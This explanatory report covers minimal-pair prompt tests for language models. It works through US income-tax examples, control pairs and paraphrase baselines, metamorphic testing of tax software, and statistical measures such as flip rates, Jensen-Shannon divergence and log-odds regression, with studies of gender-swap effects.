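# Minimal-Pair Prompt Tests: Do Language Models Adapt Their Answers When One Fact Changes?

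## What is a minimal-pair prompt test?

A minimal-pair prompt test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a particular fact into account when answering a question. The tester writes two prompts (texts that a user gives the model) that are identical except for one fact, then compares the answers. The two prompts are called a minimal pair, and the fact that differs is called the target fact. Researchers have run such tests on tax questions, medical cases and everyday decisions, where good advice can depend on the person's circumstances.

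Income tax is a clear example because anyone can calculate the right answer. Suppose that in the first prompt, a single person with a taxable income of $40,000 in 2026 asks, "How much federal income tax do I owe?" The second prompt changes only the income, to $60,000. According to the 2026 brackets published by Money, a single filer pays 10 percent on the first $12,400 of taxable income, 12 percent on income from there to $50,400, and 22 percent on the next portion. The tax on $40,000 is therefore $1,240 plus $3,312, or $4,552. The tax on $60,000 is $1,240 plus $4,560 plus $2,112, or $7,912, so the model's answer should rise by $3,360.

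The table shows four possible results, with invented answers. Its last column gives the answer to a third prompt, which keeps the income at $40,000 but changes the question to "What is my federal income tax bill?"

| Result | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right change | $4,552 | $7,912 | $4,552 |
| No change | $4,552 | $4,552 | $4,552 |
| Wrong size | $4,552 | $6,952 | $4,552 |
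| Change that a rewording also causes | $4,552 | $7,912 | $7,912 |

The model gets $6,952 if it charges 12 percent on the whole extra $20,000, as if the 12 percent bracket had no upper limit. A tax that fell as income rose would be a worse error, since even the direction of the change would be wrong. In the bottom row, the first two answers are correct, so a tester who looked only at the minimal pair would give the model full marks. But the answer also rose to $7,912 when only the phrasing changed, so the tester has no good reason to attribute the difference between the first two answers to the income.

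In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 often changed its answer. It changed its answer about as often when they paraphrased a single sentence without changing the gender.

A test therefore needs control pairs as well as minimal pairs. In a control pair, the tester makes an edit that should not change the answer, such as rewording the question or changing the taxpayer's first name. The answer change caused by rewording is called the paraphrase baseline, and the effect of changing the target fact must be larger than this baseline. In this report, adaptation means a change in the answer that has the direction the changed fact requires and, where it can be computed, the required size.

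### Why the same prompt can give two answers

Even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which a procedure then uses to pick the next token.

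Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case. A customer-support assistant has four candidates for its next token, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of candidate *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the four probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Most chatbots then sample, which means that the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Here more than one run in three would do something other than look up the order. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top candidate to 87 percent, and raising it to 2 cuts it to 45. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so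 a different draw early in a tax calculation can carry through to the final dollar figure.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs, because the software then normally picks the most probable token every time, but it doesn't eliminate it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the hardware processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. The batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how it rounds the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked.

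Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this variation in four open models small enough to run on one graphics processor, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. This complicates minimal-pair tests because an edit is most likely to change the answer when a model is close to undecided, which is also when the answer may change without an edit.

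So one answer from each prompt is weak evidence. Testers run each prompt many times or, where the developer makes them available, read the probabilities the model assigns to answers such as "yes" and "no". Probabilities show smaller changes. If an edit moves "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate (the share of pairs where the categorical answer differs between the two prompts) misses the change. Yang and colleagues point out that the shift is still real. They also note that closed models such as Claude do not expose these probabilities, which leaves repeated sampling.

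A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let c be all the text that the two prompts share, and let Y(x, c) be the model's answer when the target fact has the value x. The effect of changing the fact from a to b is

Δ = E[Y(b, c)] − E[Y(a, c)]

where E is the expected value, in practice the average over many runs. In the tax example a is $40,000, b is $60,000, and the correct Δ is $3,360. For a yes-or-no question the tester counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so that each expected value is simply the probability of "yes" and Δ is the difference between two probabilities. On a control pair Δ should be zero.

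An average can mislead, though, so it helps to look at the individual answers too. Suppose a model always gives $4,552 for the lower income, and for the higher income gives the correct $7,912 nine times in ten and $4,552 the tenth time. Then Δ is $3,024, which makes it look as if the model changes its answer by the wrong amount, even though it is exactly right on most runs and misses the change entirely on the rest.

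### Three claims of rising strength

A tester who has measured Δ might want to claim any of three things, and published work does not always keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that the answer is sensitive to the edit. This requires a Δ larger than reruns and rewordings produce, but it doesn't require the change to be a good one. For example, a model that lowered the tax bill as income rose would be highly sensitive to income, even though it adjusted the bill in the wrong direction.

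A stronger claim is that the answer adapts correctly. To test this, the tester has to compare Δ with a standard from outside the model, such as the tax brackets or the agreement of human judges.

The strongest claim is that the model represents the fact and uses it. Here, an internal representation is a state inside the model that carries the value of the fact and that the model uses as that value to produce its answer, though theories of representation differ on what this demands. Correct adaptation does not establish this claim, and a single correct pair cannot rule out cue-matching, which is producing an answer from a number or phrase without using what the fact means for the question. For example, a model might follow the rule "bigger dollar figure in the question, bigger tax." Its answer would move in the right direction when a pair raises the taxpayer's income, but in the wrong direction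 when a pair raises the deductions, because larger deductions reduce the tax.

### From grammar to decisions

Minimal pairs come from linguistics, where they are a standard tool. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a multilingual collection of such pairs, traces their use on language models to 2016 work by Tal Linzen and colleagues. Marvin and Linzen scaled the method up in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), using templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of English sentences such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh." A model passed if it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

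They objected to judging models by how well they predicted ordinary text. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model could score well on average and still fail on the hard constructions. For "The farmer near the parents smiles," their templates included all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, so that a model that always preferred singular verbs would get half of them wrong. A simple model that looked only at short runs of words got only 79 percent of the easiest pairs right. A neural network of the type then common got 94 percent of those right but did poorly on the complex ones.

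Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, expanded coverage to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. OpenAI's GPT-2, the best model they tested, chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for individual people. The researchers also explained that sentence probability can stand in for grammaticality only if the pair controls for everything else that affects probability, such as length and word choice.

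Linguists still work this way. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 pairs that differ only in which word carries the stress. For the smaller models, comparing sentence probabilities gave better results than asking the model outright which sentence was better. For the larger Gemma 4 models, asking outright worked much better, so sentence probabilities alone would have underestimated those models' ability.

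In a grammatical minimal pair, one sentence is wrong, and the model only has to assign it a lower probability than the other. A minimal-pair prompt test instead uses two valid questions, each with its own right answer. Most of the steps between these two kinds of test came from two papers published in 2020.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to items from ten existing test collections, usually edits that changed the correct answer. In one item, changing "two" dogs to "three" in a caption turned a true description of a pair of photographs into a false one. A model was counted as consistent on an item only if it got every version right. Scores on the edited items were up to 25 percent lower than on the originals, which suggested that the models had been exploiting regularities in the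 original collections. Gardner and colleagues say their method has "only negative predictive power." Failing an edited item shows that a model has the boundary between answers in the wrong place, but passing is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on software engineering to develop a testing tool called CheckList. It includes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, where an edit should change it in a known direction. They tried the tool on commercial programs that rate how positive or negative a text is. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating, but Google's system failed this test 20.8 percent of the time. It also failed 34.6 percent of the time on a test where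 adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive.

A control pair is an invariance test, and a minimal pair whose target fact should raise or lower the answer is a directional test. Neither test needs an answer key, because both rely on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs must compare. For example, a tester can know that more taxable income, other things equal, should not lower the tax without knowing the correct tax for either income.

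In March 2026, Katz wrote in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that researchers had compared probabilities on minimal pairs mostly to test grammar. But by then, researchers were already changing one fact in a prompt and checking the answer to test models on practical decisions.

A good example comes from a joke question that spread online in February 2026: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a correct answer is ambiguous too. A model might say "drive" because the user needs to bring the car, or because it gives that answer to every question of this type. To find out which, we can change the question so that the user is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The answer should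 then switch to walking.

They built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. In one of them, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the unstated problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Human raters had to agree on the better action in each version before a pair went in. Li and colleagues then ran ten models seven times on each version and computed what they call selectivity,

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is the probability that the model chooses the action the hidden constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p(R) is the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. This is the Δ from above, for an answer with two options. A model that always recommends driving has a p(A) of 1 and a selectivity of 0.

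On the constraint-present questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 was perfect. But it also chose the constraint's action 18 percent of the time when the constraint was gone, which left it with a selectivity of 0.82 and in fourth place. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 on the constraint-present questions and only 0.61 on selectivity. The range ran from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the human raters at 0.87, a figure that flatters them somewhat because their own ratings had selected the items. (The models that Li and colleagues reached through developers' interfaces were July 2026 versions.)

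In most failures, the model's answer did not change. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint's action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and across all ten models, answers switched the wrong way in only one scenario. As a control, Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, such as one about the color of the couch's cover, and these had almost no effect on the answers. They go no further than the second of the three claims. Their score measures whether a model's choice follows the constraint, and they draw no conclusion about how the model arrives at that choice.

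## How is a good pair of prompts built?

Every minimal-pair test needs a prediction of how the answer should change, and the tester should write it down before running the test. Otherwise, a tester who sees a tax figure rise by $2,400 can too easily think of a reason why that sounds about right and accept it. CORE-100, which relied on human raters, also needed such a prediction.

### Choosing the target fact and predicting the change

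A good target fact affects the answer in a way the tester can state exactly. Income in a tax question meets this standard only if the prompt makes clear whether it means income before or after deductions. Suppose a single person writes, "I earned $60,000 in 2024. How much federal income tax do I owe?" According to the IRS (2023), the US tax authority, a single person could subtract a standard deduction of $14,600 for 2024. That leaves a taxable income of $45,400 and a tax of $5,216. If the prompt instead gives $60,000 as the *taxable* income, the deduction has already been subtracted and the tax is $8,253. A tester who wrote "earned" but meant taxable income would mark a model wrong for correctly subtracting the deduction.

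The tax also depends on the year. Under the 2026 brackets, the tax on the same $60,000 of taxable income is only $7,912. So both prompts have to state the filing status, the year and the kind of income in the same words.

The prediction also needs a tolerance, meaning how far an answer can miss and still count as right. Even an income tax question can have more than one right answer. The IRS's *Tax and Earned Income Credit Tables* (2024), where people can look up their tax instead of calculating it, list $2,171 for a taxable income of $20,000 and $8,259 for $60,000. The bracket formula gives $2,168 and $8,253. The amounts differ because the tables have a single entry for each $50 band of income, and a tolerance of $10 is enough to accept either.

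The tester should set the tolerance in advance, because a generous one can decide the outcome of a test. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write small programs that calculate tax from the text of the 2021 rules. Depending on the task, the top-ranked programs were right 43 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers accepted any figure within 7 percent of the correct one, the programs scored 100 percent on every task. With that tolerance, a model could apply a 12 percent rate to all of a $40,000 taxable income in 2024 and still pass, because $4,800 is only 5 percent above the correct $4,568.

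### When nobody knows the right answer

The brackets make income tax unusually easy to check. A real return also involves credits, deductions and eligibility rules, so finding the correct figure for one household can take a professional. Software engineers call this the oracle problem because the tester has no "oracle," or dependable source of correct outputs, to check the program against.

Metamorphic relations avoid the problem because they only specify how two outputs should compare. For example, we can test a program that calculates sines without knowing any sine values, since sin(x + 2π) must equal sin(x).

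Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied this idea to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US tax returns. They argue that the method suits law especially well, because courts already reason by comparison and expect similar cases to get similar rulings. With the help of tax experts, they turned IRS publications into 16 relations. One of them concerns blind taxpayers, who get a larger standard deduction. Let F(x) be the refund that the program calculates for taxpayer x, with a negative number if x owes money. Then

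if x and y are identical except that x is blind and y is not, F(x) ≥ F(y).

The "if" part describes a minimal pair. The sign is ≥ rather than > because a larger deduction saves nothing for someone who would owe no tax anyway.

The starkest result came from a test of the earned income tax credit, which lowers the taxes of workers with low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not get the credit if their adjusted gross income (their income before the standard deduction) was above $56,844. The researchers generated random couples above the limit and made two copies of each, one with an amount on the credit line of the tax form and one with a zero there. Since neither copy qualifies, the two refunds should be equal. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed all 18,258 of these tests. The 2018 and 2019 versions, tested against those years' limits of $54,884 and $55,952,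 failed none. Apparently nobody had updated the program properly for 2020. The tests revealed the error without anyone calculating a correct refund.

For a couple who do qualify, a larger amount on the credit line should raise the refund or leave it unchanged. So the same edit can make a minimal pair for one household and a control pair for another.

A tester also has to check the prediction itself. The IRS's *Earned Income Credit in a Nutshell (2020)* lists $56,844 as the limit only for couples with three or more qualifying children. The limit was $53,330 with two children, $47,646 with one and $21,710 with none. The relation above still holds, because a couple over the highest limit is over all of them. But a tester who reversed it and predicted that any couple with an income of $50,000 qualifies would be wrong about couples with one child or none. The IRS also says that income must be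 less than the limit, while Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe couples at or below it as eligible. They disagree about a couple with exactly $56,844, so a prompt about the credit should state the number of children and avoid an income exactly at the limit.

Predictions can also become outdated when the rules change. Married people who filed separately could not claim the credit in 2020, but OpenTaxSolver wrongly allowed it in 16,381 of 19,936 tests. The law changed the following year to allow such claims, and the 2021 version passed the updated test without any repair. Like this program, a language model can satisfy a predicted relation by luck.

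Writing relations is slow and takes expertise. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023) tried using a language model for part of the work. They asked GPT-3.5 to translate 33 tax properties from plain English into formal logic. It made one or two mistakes per property on average. Most often it left out the condition that the two taxpayers are otherwise identical, without which they don't form a minimal pair. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but people can easily make the same mistake.

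### A worked example with the 2024 brackets

A relation like "more income never means less tax" is safe to assert, but a badly wrong answer can satisfy it. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a flat tax in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*. Under the 2024 brackets, which the IRS announcement confirms, a single person pays 10 percent on the first $11,600 of taxable income, 12 percent on income from $11,600 to $47,150, and 22 percent on the next portion. The tax on $60,000 is therefore $1,160 plus $4,266 plus $2,827, or $8,253.

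The table compares the correct tax with two wrong rules. One taxes all income at a flat 12 percent. The other taxes all income at the rate of the highest bracket the income reaches, an error that Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues saw when they asked language models to write tax programs. The slope is the change in tax divided by the change in income.

| | Correct tax | Flat 12 percent | Highest rate on everything |
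|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Tax on $40,000 | $4,568 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Tax on $60,000 | $8,253 | $7,200 | $13,200 |
| Slope from $20,000 to $40,000 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Slope from $40,000 to $60,000 | 18.4% | 12% | 42% |

Both wrong rules pass the test of "more income, more tax." They also have exactly the right slope from $20,000 to $40,000, even though all four of their answers at those incomes are $232 too high. Both rules tax the first $11,600 at 12 percent instead of the legal 10 percent, which adds $232 to each answer, and this error cancels when the tester subtracts one answer from the other. The effect Δ in any minimal pair is a difference, so it cannot reveal an error of the same size in both answers, and a tester who can check the individual answers should do so.

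Checking a single answer can also miss a model that uses the flat rule. At a taxable income of $49,470, the flat rule and the real brackets both give a tax of $5,936.40.

The flat rule fails once the pair crosses the bracket boundary. When income rises from $40,000 to $60,000, the correct tax rises by $3,685, which is 12 percent of the $7,150 below the boundary plus 22 percent of the $12,850 above it. Under the flat rule, the tax rises by only $2,400.

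To find this kind of error without knowing the correct tax, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use what they call higher-order metamorphic relations, which compare rates of change across several taxpayers. In their "threshold jump" test, the tester picks a base income x₀, a second income x₁ at or just below a bracket boundary, and a third income x₂ above it. With F now standing for the tax owed, the two rates of change are

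R₁ = (F(x₁) − F(x₀)) / (x₁ − x₀)

R₂ = (F(x₂) − F(x₀)) / (x₂ − x₀)

and the program passes if R₂ is larger than R₁. If we use the three incomes in the table, the correct tax has an R₁ of 12 percent and an R₂ of 15.2 percent, so it passes. The flat rule has 12 percent for both and fails.

But the rule that charges the highest rate on everything passes easily, with an R₂ of 27 percent, although it overcharges the person with $60,000 by $4,947. To catch this error, the tester has to predict how large the slope can be. No part of a $60,000 taxable income falls in a bracket above 22 percent, so no slope in this range should be higher than 22 percent. For both language models and programs, "the slope should go up" is therefore a better prediction than "the tax should go up," and a prediction that includes a number is better than either.

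The incomes also must not all lie inside the 12 percent bracket, because the flat rule's slope is correct there and comparing slopes cannot expose it. One formula that Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print has this weakness. It requires two slopes inside that bracket to differ by less than 0.12, and a flat tax meets this requirement because its slopes are equal.

They also tested whether the extra comparisons helped. In their system, language models wrote tax programs, and other model-run components checked the programs for violations of the relations and sent faulty ones back for repair. The hardest task concerned payouts from pensions and retirement accounts. The worst of ten GPT-4o-mini programs for this task passed 45 percent of the test cases when the system checked no relations, 55 percent when it checked pairs and 69 percent when it compared slopes. These results come from a small 2024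 model, but they suggest that slope comparisons found errors that pairs had missed.

### One pair or a ladder of values

A single pair of prompts gives only two data points, so it cannot show whether the answer changes in a straight line, a curve, a step or a bend as the target fact changes. To find out, the tester needs a ladder, which is the same prompt with a series of values for that fact.

The American Opportunity Tax Credit, which helps with college costs, is a good test case because it covers all of the first $2,000 in expenses, a quarter of the next $2,000, and nothing beyond that. For expenses of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, the credit should be $1,000, $2,000, $2,250, $2,500 and $2,500. A tester who compared only $1,000 with $2,000 would test only the range where the credit covers every dollar.

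Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print an example of a program that failed at the first bend. As expenses went from $1,000 to $2,000 to $3,000, it lowered the tax bill by $1,200 each time. The system flagged the result because the second drop should have been much smaller than the first. (The first drop was wrong too, since it should have been $1,000, but a comparison between the two slopes does not reveal that.)

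Which incomes to test depends on what the tester wants to learn. Near the 2024 bracket boundary of $47,150, the correct and flat rules barely differ: going from $47,000 to $47,300 adds $51 of tax under the correct rule and $36 under the flat rule. If each answer may be off by $10, the tester cannot tell which rule the model used. With a wider pair, $40,000 and $60,000, the two rules differ by $1,285.

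A wide pair gives little idea of where a model puts the boundary, though. Suppose a model uses the right rates but the 2021 boundary of $40,525. On the wide pair, the tax it calculates rises by about $660 too much, which could have many causes. On a ladder with $2,000 steps, the tax it calculates would rise by $440 between $41,000 and $43,000, where the correct amount is $240. The steps above $47,150 would be right, and this pattern points to an outdated boundary.

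The values in a pair can also be too close together. The IRS tables give the same tax for every income within a $50 band, so if both incomes in a pair fall in the same band, the correct answer doesn't change. The tables also reflect the higher tax rate above $47,150, where a single person's tax rises by $11 from one band to the next instead of $6.

For yes-or-no questions, the best values are usually close to the threshold. For example, a couple with three children might ask whether they qualified for the earned income tax credit in 2020. If the two prompts give incomes of $30,000 and $90,000, a model can get both right from a vague idea that the credit is for people who don't earn much. If the incomes are $56,000 and $57,000, it needs a figure close to the actual limit. A good control pair would be $57,000 and $58,000, because the edit is the same size and the numbers look much alike, but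 the answer should be "no" both times.

The form of the question also matters. The credit shrinks gradually as income approaches the limit, so a couple just below the limit gets very little. As income crosses the limit, the answer to "Do we qualify?" changes from yes to no, but the answer to "How much do we get?" barely changes.

### Making the edit

To change one fact in a prompt, the tester also has to change every detail that depends on it. Someone who mentions a salary of $40,000 may also mention monthly pay of $3,333 or say that half the salary, $20,000, goes to rent. If the tester changes the salary but misses one of these, the prompt gives two incomes and has no single right answer, and the model may look unresponsive because the edit was incomplete. Tax software avoids this problem because it takes each fact in a separate field. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver has 110 input fields,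 and a tester can change one and leave the other 109 alone.

Reading the edited prompt on its own helps the tester check whether it describes a possible person. If a couple's total income goes up to $57,000 but the wages they list still add up to $56,000, the prompt contradicts itself. The tester should also confirm that the correct answer to each version still matches the prediction. A higher income can make a person ineligible for a credit, for instance, and then the tax rises for two reasons. Asking for the tax before credits avoids this problem.

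Deleting a fact from a prompt tests something different from replacing it. Suppose the prompt is only, "I'm single. How much federal income tax do I owe for 2024?" The income is now an unspecified variable, something that the prompt leaves open and the model may fill in. The model might ask for the income, explain the brackets or assume a typical salary. No dollar figure is correct, so the tester cannot calculate how much the answer should have changed. Deletion can show what a model assumes when a fact is missing, or whether it asks for it, but it is a poor way to measure whether the model adapts to income.

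The choice is less clear with yes-or-no facts. On a tax form, an empty box for blindness means the taxpayer is not blind. A prompt that doesn't mention blindness leaves the matter open, although most readers would assume the person can see. Writing "I am not blind" settles it, but few people would volunteer that, and the oddity might affect the answer. One solution is to run three versions: "I am blind," "I am not blind," and no mention at all. If the model calculates the same tax for the last two, the tester can use either as the comparison.

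### Fixing the answer format and adding control pairs

Both prompts should end with the same instruction about the format of the answer, such as "Give the tax before credits as one figure in whole dollars." If the model replies "probably somewhere between $4,000 and $5,000," the tester can't calculate the exact difference between the two answers. If the question is whether to do something, the instruction can list the options.

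The tester must also decide whether the model may write out its reasoning first, which can raise or lower scores substantially. When Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had GPT-4o reason through the rules before writing a program for the earned income tax credit, the worst of its ten programs passed 77 percent of the test cases, up from 65 percent. For the college credit, the same instruction lowered its best program's score from 98 percent to 68 percent. So both prompts in a pair need the same instruction, and a result under one format may not hold under another.

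Finally, the tester builds control pairs by rewording the question or by changing a fact that should be irrelevant. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) gives the example of a taxpayer's race, which should not affect the outcome of an audit.

Changing a name or a race is a fairly easy control for a tax question because it changes no numbers. A model that raised the tax whenever a dollar figure in the prompt went up would pass it. A harder control changes a dollar figure that looks relevant but, for this person, isn't. US taxpayers who itemize can deduct only the medical expenses above 7.5 percent of their adjusted gross income. For someone with an adjusted gross income of $60,000, that threshold is $4,500, so raising the medical bills from $1,000 to $4,000 should leave the tax unchanged. Raising them by the same amount, from $5,000 to $8,000,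 adds $3,000 to the person's itemized deductions and should lower the tax if they itemize and have tax to pay.

Controls like this find errors. In 2022, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested whether the 2021 version of OpenTaxSolver kept the refund the same when medical expenses changed but stayed below the 7.5 percent threshold. It failed 5,508 of 27,348 tests. The software gave people a deduction for expenses that were too small to count.

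## How large must a change in the answer be to count?

OpenTaxSolver always gives the same refund for the same inputs, so a single control pair with two different refunds reveals a bug. Language models change some of their answers even after a harmless edit, so a tester who sees an answer change in a minimal pair has to find out how often harmless edits change it too.

Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 medical exam questions, leaving out any where the patient's gender was relevant. They tested two open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that larger model's outputs. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changed its answer in 14.9 percent of pairs after a gender swap and in 14.1 percent after a paraphrase. If gender mattered no more than rewording, a gap at least this large would still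 appear 27 percent of the time (a p-value of 0.27), so the gap could easily be chance.

The other model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0 percent after a paraphrase (p = 0.04 for the difference). Gender probably did affect this model, but rewording can explain all but 1.4 points of the 7.4 percent flip rate. The flip rate alone therefore overstates the effect of gender about fivefold.

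### Every edit is also a rewording

Changing a fact in a prompt requires changing its words. To make a patient female, a tester could replace "man" with "woman," change the pronouns, or add the line "Patient gender: female." These versions state the same fact in different tokens, so the model's answer may change because of the wording rather than the fact.

Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology. Exercise is a medical example, since its effect may depend on whether the patient swims or lifts weights. We can speak of a single effect of exercise only if every kind has the same effect. Likewise, gender has a single effect on the model's answer only if the effect is the same however the prompt expresses gender. Epidemiologists call this condition treatment variation irrelevance.

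When the condition fails, a tester can define the edit so narrowly that it has only one version, or word the fact in many ways and check that the effect holds across them. Yang and colleagues instead use a paraphrase baseline, and they liken a paraphrase to a placebo.

Some effects are clearly larger than this baseline. In *Framing Matters* (2026), which covers six model families, retelling a situation in value-laden language flipped decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while retelling it more vividly flipped them no more often than paraphrasing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the preferences that models express in different deployment contexts. Changing the context significantly shifted those preferences in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for rewording.

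### Thirty flips against twenty-six

Suppose a tester changes the target fact in 200 prompts, and the model's answer flips in 30 of them. The tester also paraphrases the same 200 prompts, and the answer flips in 26. The flip rates are 15 and 13 percent, so changing the target fact seems to add 2 percentage points beyond paraphrasing.

To judge whether 2 points could be luck, we need the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new prompts. If we treat the two sets of pairs as independent, it is

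√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points, which is more than the difference itself. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −4.8 to +8.8 points. So the edit might flip far more answers than a paraphrase does, or it might flip fewer. With 26 flips among the paraphrased pairs, the edited pairs would need about 39 to pass a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level.

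The two sets are not independent, though, because both start from the same 200 prompts, and when the model is undecided on a question, its answer tends to flip after any edit. Suppose 16 prompts flipped both times. These can't show which kind of edit is more disruptive, so the comparison depends on the 14 prompts that flipped only after the target fact changed and the 10 that flipped only after the paraphrase. If both kinds of edit were equally disruptive, the chance that the fact change would account for at least 14 of these 24 flips would be the chance of getting 14 or more heads in 24 coin tosses, which is 27 percent.

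Pairing the prompts this way reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, which is still too large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the tester would need about 1,850 prompts with pairing, or about 3,700 without it. Rerunning the same 200 prompts can't replace adding new ones, because reruns average out only the noise from the model's random sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

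Now suppose that 28 of the 30 flips after the edit went from "no" to "yes," while the 26 flips after paraphrasing went 13 each way. The flip rates are still 15 and 13 percent, so a tester who only counted flips would miss a strong effect. The edit raised the share of "yes" answers by 13 points (28 minus 2, out of 200), and the paraphrases didn't change it.

### Flips, probabilities and direction

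The flip rate ignores direction, and it also ignores any shift in probability that leaves the most likely answer in place. Where the model's probabilities are available, a tester can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

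JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

where k runs over the answers. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

To measure direction, the tester can use regression. This usually starts by converting each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at even odds and have no upper or lower limit. The model is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

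where Δᵢ is the change in log-odds between the baseline and the edited version of prompt i. The tester sets dᵢ to +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for the opposite edit, and εᵢ is whatever the edit doesn't explain. The regression coefficient β is then the average shift in the chosen direction.

The table shows how the three measures treat some invented shifts.

| Probability of "yes" | Most likely answer flips? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
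|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 | −0.08 |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |

The flip rate counts only the first row, where the shift is very small. The divergence is the same for the last two rows, although their shifts are in opposite directions. Regression keeps the sign of the shift, but β comes out near zero if an edit pushes half the prompts strongly toward "yes" and half strongly toward "no."

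Yang and colleagues used all three measures on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for each person's profession, then swapped the person's gender. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but β was about −0.5, which means that making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. That would cut a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent. Few answers flipped because the model was rarely close to even odds, so the flip rate alone could make it look practically unbiased.

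They swapped the biographies in both directions, male to female and female to male, which helps separate the effect of gender from the effect of rewording. If any edit lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.3, swaps to female might shift them by −0.8 and swaps to male by +0.2. The estimate of β would still be −0.5, because the effect common to both swaps cancels.

### Matching the length of the edit

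The baseline flip rate depends on how much of the prompt the paraphrase changes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase patients' messages at five levels, from 5 to 60 percent of the tokens, and asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the paraphrases changed more tokens. A gender swap that changes 3 percent of the tokens would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that changes 20 percent, and a long edit would look powerful compared with a short paraphrase.

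*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a scenario about a stock trade. Changing the manager's name or the stock's ticker symbol had weak to moderate effects on four models' verdicts (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Changing the wording and sentence structure had effects above 0.53.

Yang and colleagues had each paraphrase change about the same share of tokens as the edit it was a control for. They told GPT-5.2 how many tokens it had changed and had it try again, up to 50 times, until the share was within half a percentage point of the target. In one 58-token message about arms that ache after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense."

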